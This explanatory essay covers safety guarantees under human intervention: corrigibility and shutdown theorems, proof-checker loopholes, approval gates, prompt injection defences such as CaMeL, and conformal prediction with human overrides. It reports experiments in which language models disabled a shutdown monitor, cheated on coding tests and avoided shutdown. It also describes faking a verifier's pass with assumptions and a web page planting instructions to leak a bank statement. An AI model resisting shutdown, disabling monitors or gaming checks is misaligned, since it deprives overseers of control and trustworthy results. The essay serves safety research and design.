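Modern AI systems acquire their goals through training rather than from formulas written by developers, so those goals may differ from what the developers intended. Nayebi addresses this problem with a theorem about learned scores. If the learned total reward is never wrong by more than ε₁, and the agent's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε₂, the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most C(4ε₁ + ε₂). The constant C is the sum of 1/Δ over three safety gaps Δ. Each gap measures how much the safety scores outweigh what the agent could gain by breaking a safety rule.

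In the example, the gap for waiting is one point, so C is at least 1. Keeping failures below 1% would require 4ε₁ + ε₂ to be less than 0.01 points, in a sum where waiting alone counts for 73. Larger weights widen the gaps but also magnify errors. If the learned score for waiting can be wrong by e, the total can be wrong by e times that score's weight, while the gap is less than twice that weight. The theorem's limit on failures is then always more than 2e. And e has to be the largest error in any possible situation, which no finite set of tests can establish for a neural network. The objection was mostly about what Nayebi describes as the remaining, ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation.

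A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, but its conditions are very hard to meet. Let M be the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. Each gap must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount on later rewards. The gap for reversibility is smaller than its weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than M/4. γ must therefore be below 1/9, so the agent hardly plans ahead. The theorem guarantees that the person benefits only if the expected task score is at its maximum in every round, and even then it permits no error.

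Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break these rules. If somebody tampers with an agent during an intervention, there may be no general way to verify it before returning control to it. Checking its behaviour over a fixed number of steps is still feasible.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes an existing goal and changes how the agent is rewarded. It lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty. The reward for each action is then the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused correction, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts.

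Suppose a robot earns 10 by going straight to its target and 9 by first detouring to disable its off switch. If shutdown is likely enough to reduce the direct route's average value to 5, the robot does better on its original goal by taking the detour. Under the new reward, going straight and accepting shutdown earns 10 plus the bonus, while the detour earns at most 9 plus the bonus, so the robot goes straight to the target and stops if asked.

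Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation, and that the agent also accepts overrides in the middle of an action. Until the first correction arrives, the agent performs as well as one with the original goal, assuming an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. Every way of blocking corrections must also have at least a small downside for the agent, because the new reward doesn't discourage blocking that has none.

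Hudson answers the objection about trained systems by arguing that this reward always favours accepting a correction over refusing it, so training should encourage acceptance even in a system that doesn't consistently pursue any goal. The argument is plausible but unproven. In an experiment, three language models received programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they faced shutdown by a monitor if their reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When instructed to pass the tests and informed that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time but still cheated about 92% of the time.

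In experiments on ordinary models, resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which thirteen models learned partway through a list of maths problems that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In other researchers' tests, explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are equally weak evidence that a system will accept shutdown, unless the test used the same instructions the system has in service.

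Some of these proofs also depend on what people do after an intervention. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down. If the system could escape its inner enclosure, it would do so and press the off button. The paper's informal theorem is that nobody would then build a dangerously capable system. This assumes that capabilities grow without large jumps, that the system pursues its goal correctly, and that people build nothing stronger after the button is pressed. A company under commercial pressure might well break the last assumption.

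None of these theorems covers returning control to the agent. In Nayebi's model, shutdown is permanent, and Hudson compares performance only until the first correction. An agent that provably accepts an override can still resume control in a state outside the verified set, or with a misleading memory like the interrupted drone's.

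## Re-checking an output that a person has edited or approved

A person can change what a machine does by editing its output before anyone uses it, without taking over the machine's controls. Suppose engineers have proved that a hospital's software never recommends more than 10 units of a drug. The software recommends 8 units for a patient, but a nurse mistakenly changes the 8 to 80, and the pump delivers 80 units.

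If rec(p) is the recommendation for patient p, the theorem is

rec(p) ≤ 10 for every p.

The theorem is still true after the edit, but it covers the recommendation, and the pump delivers whatever number is on the order.

### Checking after the edit

The simplest repair is to make the pump refuse any dose above 10, whoever entered it. Engineers can then prove that the delivered dose is at most 10 for every patient and every edit, as long as nobody bypasses the pump. The check has to come after the last point where anyone can change the dose. If the nurse's screen checks the dose and somebody then copies it to the pump by hand, the number entered into the pump is unchecked.

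The new check covers only the limit. If a nurse types 3 instead of 8, the dose passes. A second dose of 8 an hour later also passes, unless the pump adds up the doses. The software may have allowed for the patient's kidney function, which the pump can't check. If the nurse is editing the dose because the software had the wrong weight for the patient, it is better to correct the weight and run the software again. The theorem covers every input, so it covers the new recommendation too.

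Some patients do need more than 10 units, for instance because they have become tolerant to an opioid. If the pump always refuses, nurses may get round it by giving two doses of 7. The hospital could instead settle for a weaker property:

dose ≤ 10, or dose ≤ 20 and a second nurse has confirmed it.

This always stops the dose of 80 and allows a dose of 14 with a second signature. The second nurse must judge whether 14 is right for the patient, and will probably look less carefully if one in ten doses needs confirming than if one in a thousand does.

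### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, was not formally verified, but it shows what can happen when a machine fails to register an edit. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays takes a much stronger electron beam, so the beam's settings had to match the position of a turntable that put the right equipment in its path. On 21 March the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She then pressed return to skip through the other entries, which were correct. The screen showed that the parameters were "verified" and the beam was ready. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations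 estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

Once the entries were complete, one routine read the mode, chose the beam's settings and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It checked for further edits only while setting the first magnet. If the operator changed the mode after that and was back at the bottom of the screen before the magnets were ready, the routine missed the change, but a separate routine that positioned the turntable detected it. The turntable was then set for electrons and the beam for X-rays, and the software apparently did not check that the two matched.

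Unlike the nurse, this operator edited an input. That should be safer, but it is safe only if the machine recalculates everything that depended on the old value, and the Therac-25 recalculated only part of it.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it appeared only when the edit was fast. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly. In effect, the software relied on an unwritten assumption that operators take a while to correct a mistake, and with practice this operator had become too fast for it. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, AECL had also sped up data entry after operators complained that it took too long, by letting them copy the treatment data with the return key instead of retyping it.

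The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same fault. At the University of Chicago it blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using the machine, because they made many mistakes and edited them in unusual ways. Independent circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was at risk. They checked the actual equipment just before the beam would come on, so they worked regardless of how the wrong settings had arisen. Leveson and Turner therefore put less weight on the coding error than on AECL's decision to rely on software for safety.

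### What an edit does to verified code

Programs are easier to deal with than doses because a computer can repeat the proof after an edit. A proof of a program belongs to one version of the program, one specification and a list of things that the checker takes on trust, such as the compiler. Here is a simple version of the dose software in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
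method Recommend(weight: int) returns (dose: int)
  requires weight > 0
  ensures 0 <= dose <= 10
{
  dose := weight / 10;
  if dose > 10 { dose := 10; }
}
```

The "requires" line is the assumption and the "ensures" line is the guarantee, so together they form a contract. Suppose another method adds up four of these doses, and the verifier has proved that the total is at most 40.

If a programmer deletes the line that caps the dose, the verifier rejects Recommend, because a 150 kg patient would get 15 units. It does not need to recheck the other method. *Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains that the verifier checks a method's requirements wherever another method calls it, and that the called method may then assume them. The proof about the total uses only Recommend's contract, so the contract determines how much an edit invalidates.

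| Edit to Recommend | What needs checking again |
|---|---|
| New calculation, same contract | Recommend |
| Stronger guarantee, such as dose ≤ 8 | Recommend |
| Weaker guarantee, such as dose ≤ 20 | Recommend and every method that calls it |
| Stricter requirement, such as weight ≤ 150 | Recommend and every method that calls it |

An edit that keeps the contract or strengthens its guarantee is a refinement, so it can't invalidate any caller's proof. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 in both the guarantee and the code is more dangerous, because the verifier can't check which limit is right. It accepts the new Recommend and reports only one error, that the total may now exceed 40. If no other method had relied on the limit, it would report no error.

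A check can fail even when the edit did no harm. The Dafny reference manual notes that some proofs become slower or fail after changes that make no logical difference. A programmer who knows the edit is harmless may be tempted to suppress the verifier's error.

### Ways round the checker

This is easy in Dafny, where the programmer can replace the cap with the line `assume {:axiom} dose <= 10;`. The verifier assumes the condition is true and reports success, but the line has no effect in the compiled program, so the 150 kg patient gets 15 units. The verifier allows such assumptions by default, though it has an option to require a proof of each one.

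Assumptions that contradict each other are worse, because any program satisfies a specification that rests on them. Dafny's developers warn on their blog (Dafny (2023)) that it is easy to introduce a contradiction by accident when describing code that Dafny can't see. Suppose the programmer assumes that an external search routine always returns the position of the requested item in a list. Once the program searches for an item that isn't in the list, the verifier can prove anything. Dafny can also insert runtime checks on whether external code meets its contract, much as the pump tests the nurse's number.

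Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks, has similar loopholes. A writer can put `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the editor still shows its check marks next to a theorem if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem depends on. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms, so any other entry is an extra assumption.

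The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), used another loophole to make Lean accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of that theorem. Lean can run a calculation as compiled code and accept the result. When asked for a one-character piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logic gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Trail of Bits could prove any statement from that contradiction. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, was not at fault, and `#print axioms` showed the extra assumption that the compiled result was correct.

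In Rust, the compiler normally guarantees that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, the programmer may use operations that the compiler can't check, such as reading the tenth entry of a table without first checking the table's length. If somebody later edits ordinary code outside the block so that the table has only eight entries, the compiler still accepts the program, which then reads memory beyond the table. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) sets out the condition that a library containing unsafe code must satisfy for the guarantee to hold in programs that use it. Somebody has to prove that condition for each library and check it again after an edit.

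After any edit, a reviewer should check that the output passes and compare its list of assumptions with the previous one, because an added assumption can be the reason it passes.

### What people certified for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. No one can read that much code in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds: the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and independent checkers accept the proof.

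Computers can establish everything on this list except what the statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Others are much harder to vet. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In a collection of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 of the files didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper.

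The mechanical checks also guarded against tampering. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the local copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered its definitions. The code ran on Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault Trail of Bits exploited, but this did no harm because the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

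Users also have to trust the kernel, and in 2026 AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this led to a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The communities ran con-leche and several other checkers on an exported copy of the Riemann proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the checks.

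If somebody edited the 17 million lines, computers could repeat these checks without new human judgement, provided the statement stayed the same. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof. Experts can settle once what the Riemann hypothesis means, but whether 10 units is the right dose limit may depend on the patient.

### A gate that blocks every unapproved action

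Where people approve outputs instead of editing them, designers can prove that the approval process lets an action take effect only if someone has already approved that same action. For this, the software has to tie each approval to the exact text of the action and withdraw the approval if the text changes. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one command and run another.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, prove a property of this kind for robots controlled by AI agents. Every request goes through an admission test and then a policy check, which can allow it, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. The robot accepts commands only from this gate, and the gate forwards only requests it has allowed or modified, so any request that reaches the robot must have passed both checks. Their simulation logs contain no exception. The logs cover 240,000 trials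 across six methods, so about 40,000 test the gate itself.

The proof covers only what happens before a request goes to a person. The theorem holds however badly the person decides, if approval changes "escalate" to "allow". It would be false if approval sent the request straight to the robot, because that would create a second route.

In the simulated test, approvals were random, so dangerous requests made up the same share of approved requests as of all requests sent to people for approval. A gate with a random approver therefore satisfies the theorem but makes the average approved action no safer. The framework stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but the theorem would also hold if that figure were much lower, because it guarantees only that every action is checked. The test couldn't show whether real approvers do better than chance.

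### How often people approve

Some of the best evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software and may ask permission before each command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who never reads anything approves 100%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

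The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also published the figures to justify letting an automated classifier approve actions by default. Even so, 13.6% is far from what careful review would produce, and the fall over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each command would still have let 110 through, because the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116, so multiplying the two failure rates would overstate what the person's check adds.

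The classifier has not been formally verified either. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions the agent attempted in real use, mostly because it treated something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

Many users also approve commands in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with those requests turned off. If a gate counts a standing rule as approval, its theorem still holds even though nobody has looked at the command.

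People review an agent's requests more critically when the requests are less frequent and each covers more. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. If a safety argument relies on an approval step, that step should therefore be rare. Its designer can test whether it works as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless request that ought to be refused.

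### Approvals that release private information

An approval can also make an exception to a guarantee about secrecy. Suppose an agent can read a user's email and browse the web. The strictest guarantee is noninterference, which means that an outsider would see no difference if only the private data changed. An agent that satisfies it can't even tell a colleague when the user is free. Practical systems therefore allow declassification, the deliberate release of some private information, often after the user approves.

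The danger is that an attacker may influence what the user is asked to release. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, call a system robust if an attacker who can interfere with it learns no more than one who only watches. One way to state this uses two sets of private data, s and s′, and two attacks, a and a′:

if an outsider can't tell s from s′ under attack a, the outsider can't tell them apart under a′ either.

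Suppose two mailboxes contain the same meeting time but different bank statements, and the user asks the agent to send a colleague the time. If the agent visits a harmless web page while doing this, outsiders learn only the time and cannot tell the mailboxes apart. If the page instead contains hidden instructions to attach the bank statement to a message, and the user clicks "approve", outsiders can tell them apart. The user approved the release, but it was not robust, because the attacker chose what the user was asked to approve.

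*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that prevents much of this. One language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, so instructions hidden on a web page can't add a step to the program. A second model extracts information from emails and web pages but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every action. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

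When the policy forbids an action, CaMeL can ask the user whether to go ahead. A "yes" overrides the labels, so the guarantee for that action depends on the user's attention. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that too many such requests would wear users down. Showing where each part of the request came from would help, for example that the recipient's address came from a web page and not the user's contacts. A false sentence in an email can also end up in a summary without breaking any rule about where data may go, so the user still has to judge whether what the agent reports is true.

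### Approving every case, reviewing later or sampling

Approving every output takes time, and a pilot in Utah reduces the checking in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The pilot began in October 2026. Each stage supports a different guarantee about the software.

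| Patients | What a physician does | What engineers could prove |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | No prescription takes effect without approval |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Every decision reaches a physician by a deadline, if the software enforces one |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Every decision has a known chance of being sampled |

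Only approval in advance can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. Later review can correct the prescription, which may be good enough for an acne cream but not for the 80 units. However, the physician has less reason to hurry during later review, because no patient is waiting.

Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 chosen at random. A single wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If a fault affects 10 of the 200 every week, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them in the first week, and the chance rises to nearly 99% within four weeks.

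The earlier stages have to justify the move to sampling. If a physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If there are none in 500, the limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. A physician who notices only half could approve 100 prescriptions in a row while the true rate was almost 6%. Utah could measure how many errors physicians notice by mixing in some prescriptions that are known to be wrong, as long as none of them reaches a patient.

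Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limit holds regardless of how carefully anyone reviews the prescriptions, and it caps the harm from an error a physician misses. If a physician substitutes a drug that isn't on the list, the limit no longer applies, and somebody has to check the new drug for that patient.

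## Measuring statistical guarantees when people may reject the advice

A system can also offer a person a short list of answers to choose from, with a guarantee that the right answer is usually on the list. For example, a program might show a doctor three possible diagnoses for a rash. The guarantee covers only the list, but the treatment depends on which diagnosis the doctor picks, and a doctor who may reject the advice can pick one that isn't on the list.

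### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, from the output of any classifier. The designer chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, on average over similar cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which uses n past cases with known answers, kept separate from the classifier's training data.

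The method scores each past case by how low the classifier rated the true answer, for example 1 minus the probability it gave that answer. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The new case's true answer also has a score, which is still unknown. If the new case is like the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 95, in which case the true answer is in the set.

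This argument works for any classifier, though a poor one produces large sets. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. The guarantee no longer holds if a clinic starts seeing different kinds of patients.

The 95% is also an average across patients. If nine patients in ten have common conditions and the sets cover 99% of them, the sets could cover as few as 59% of the remaining patients and still reach 95% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes misread the figure as applying to each patient. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

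### From the set to the decision

Suppose the sets contain the true answer in exactly 95% of cases, and a person must choose from the set. They choose correctly 90% of the time when the true answer is there, and are always wrong when it isn't. Their accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Accuracy therefore can't exceed coverage, and it can be much lower if the person chooses badly.

If the person may leave the set, accuracy becomes

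0.95a + 0.05b,

where a is the chance of a correct answer when the set contains it and b is the chance when it doesn't. The ceiling disappears, because b can be above zero. If b is 40%, the freedom to leave the set adds 2 percentage points. But people may also leave sets that contain the answer, and the gain is gone if a drops from 90% to 87.9%.

When people may choose an option outside the set, the designer also loses control over the errors, because they depend partly on when people decide to leave the set, which the calibration data don't measure. If people must choose from the set, a smaller α means that fewer sets omit the correct answer but people have more options to choose from, and the designer can look for the α that best balances the two.

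The coverage of prediction sets can be much higher than the accuracy of the people using them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave people prediction sets to help them identify the emotion in online comments. The sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time, but the people using them were right only 59.1% of the time.

### Confined and free choice

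Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared the two arrangements directly. They recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 judgements about 1,200 blurred or distorted photographs from 16 categories. In the confined version, people had to choose from the prediction set. In the free version, they could also click "Other" and pick any remaining category.

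People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Confined choice gave higher accuracy than free choice at every competitive value of α. At very high values, the difference disappeared because many sets were empty, and both versions let people choose anything when the set was empty.

In the free version, people found the right answer outside the set less often than they missed a right answer inside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say this is why free choice did worse. This explains only part of the difference, because some people who missed the right answer had picked a wrong one from the set, and restricting them to the set would not have helped. The participants were also not experts, and a radiologist may have better grounds than a layperson for choosing an answer outside the set.

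In a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks, Cresswell and colleagues found that people given prediction sets they could reject were more accurate than people given no help. Participants knew the coverage, which is how often the sets contain the correct answer, and chose from the sets at about that rate, for example 95% of the time when coverage was 94%. But they didn't necessarily reject the sets that lacked the correct answer. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted.

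A newer experiment extends confinement to sequences of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people fight simulated wildfires on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, an AI system limited which burning squares the player could put out. With the best limit, players scored about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the AI system alone. The study didn't test advice that players could reject, so it doesn't replicate the comparison between confined and free choice.

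The main objection to confinement is that it makes some people wrong who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. To estimate it, they assume that anyone who can pick the right answer from a large set could also pick it from a smaller set that still contains it. Under that assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the set omits the right answer. If the sets omit the right answer in 5% of cases, and people alone are right in 40% of those, the harm is 2%.

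Nobody can test that assumption, because it compares what one person did with what the same person would have done otherwise. A weaker version, that people on average do at least as well with smaller sets, is testable but gives only a range for the harm. The upper limit adds every case in which the person is wrong when working alone and the set contains the answer. In the example, these cases add 21%, so the harm is between 2% and 23%.

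Every tested system that restricted choice caused some harm. The most accurate systems no longer qualified when harm had to stay below 1%. A hospital considering a system that restricts choice therefore has to decide whether higher average accuracy justifies preventing some doctors from entering a correct diagnosis.

### Fairness after an override

Fairness guarantees have the same weakness. Suppose a risk score recommends cash bail, a deposit that an arrested person must pay to be released, for 30% of people in each of two groups. The recommendations satisfy parity, which requires that both groups receive them at the same rate. Now suppose judges reject bail recommendations more often for group A.

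| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score recommends bail | 300 | 300 |
| Judge releases despite a bail recommendation | 120 | 30 |
| Judge imposes bail despite a release recommendation | 35 | 35 |
| Final bail decisions | 215 (21.5%) | 305 (30.5%) |

The difference isn't necessarily unjust, since the score may have overestimated the risk for group A. But parity in the recommendations doesn't guarantee parity in the decisions. Overrides can also break a guarantee of equal error rates. If the score recommends bail for 20% of the people in each group who would have caused no trouble, and judges release half of these people without bail in group A but only a tenth in group B, the rates of needless bail become 10% and 18%.

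Making a guarantee equal across groups can increase inequality in outcomes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people tasks to do with no help, with ordinary prediction sets, or with other types of set, including sets adjusted to have the same coverage for every group. They measured how much each type of set raised the odds of a correct answer. The table gives the figure for the group that benefited most divided by the figure for the group that benefited least, so 1 means equal benefit.

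| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The likely cause is set size. To raise coverage for a group that is hard to classify, the method has to give that group larger sets, which help people less. In the photograph task, equalising coverage increased the largest difference between groups in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. The researchers recommend equalising set size instead, but their evidence is a correlation across three tasks, so a designer who follows this advice should still measure the decisions people make.

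### Judges and risk scores

Courts provide some of the best field evidence on rejected advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a randomised trial of a risk-assessment score in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the trial as the first randomised field trial of how risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The score uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The researchers computed the score for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

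| Judge's decision | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond despite a bail recommendation | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail despite a signature bond recommendation | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Showing judges the score changed few of their decisions. Judges who saw it still rejected nearly half of its bail recommendations, so a fairness test of the recommendations alone would be weak evidence about who had to pay bail.

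Finding out whether the judges were right is harder. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither. Only the first error is visible, because nobody observes how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. The number of needless bail decisions is the number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did behave well. The first number is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves apart from chance. It therefore cancels when the researchers compare the halves, so they can estimate the difference in errors without knowing either total. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, of whom 600 get a signature bond and behave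 well. Another 150 get one and cause trouble when the score is withheld, against 140 when it is shown. Showing the score has then prevented 10 errors per 1,000 people.

In the actual trial, showing judges the score did not significantly improve their accuracy. Always following the score would have been significantly less accurate than the judges' decisions for predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and would have tended to impose bail on more people who didn't need it. Letting judges reject the recommendations appears to have prevented errors in this county.

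### When rejecting the advice helps

Rejecting an AI system's advice can improve accuracy only where the person is right and the system is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI checker's confidence to find such cases. The checker and human raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI model. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

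Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI system had found raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. People relied too much on the AI system when they saw its verdict and confidence. The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice.

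Later studies on a wider range of tasks were less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human and AI answers by confidence and reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed a person. On the questions where it was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

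Help from an AI model can also make people's errors more like the model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about detecting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. Groups of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model often erred on different questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy.

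Where the model was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups shown three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. With another model, which divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, accuracy in the cases it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose where the models were right, so overall accuracy changed by about two points or less. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't prove that the help caused the differences. Still, overall accuracy can hide a loss of the corrections that human review is meant to provide. As with the approval of coding agents' commands, multiplying the person's error rate by the machine's would overstate the protection.

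Designers can also take into account that people may reject an algorithm's advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment with 1,083 people. Recommendations designed to complement people's own judgement led to better decisions than either the people or the algorithm made alone, while ordinary predictions led to decisions that were only as good. Participants often rejected the algorithm's advice on engineering candidates, and were right to do so.

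### What to log and how to estimate the effect

A useful log contains the advice, the person's decision, the reason for any override and the eventual outcome. The person should enter the reason before the outcome is known, since hindsight could change it. Recording what the person would decide before seeing the advice also helps, because otherwise readers of the log can't tell whether someone agreed with the machine or copied it. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that asking for this initial decision can also reduce over-reliance.

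Comparing outcomes after overrides with outcomes after followed advice can make helpful overrides look harmful, because people don't override at random. Suppose 10% of patients have complications when doctors follow the advice and 30% when they override it. Doctors may be overriding mainly for the sickest patients. If 40% of the patients whose doctors overrode the advice would have had complications under it, the overrides prevented a quarter of those complications.

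A hospital could avoid this problem by deciding at random, case by case, whether the doctor may reject the advice, and then comparing outcomes between the two halves, with all cases included. This doesn't require assuming that overridden cases resemble the others, but it needs a lot of data. If doctors override in 10% of cases and each override lowers the risk of complications by 4 percentage points, the overall rate changes by only 0.4 points. Starting from a rate of 10%, the hospital would need about 87,000 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

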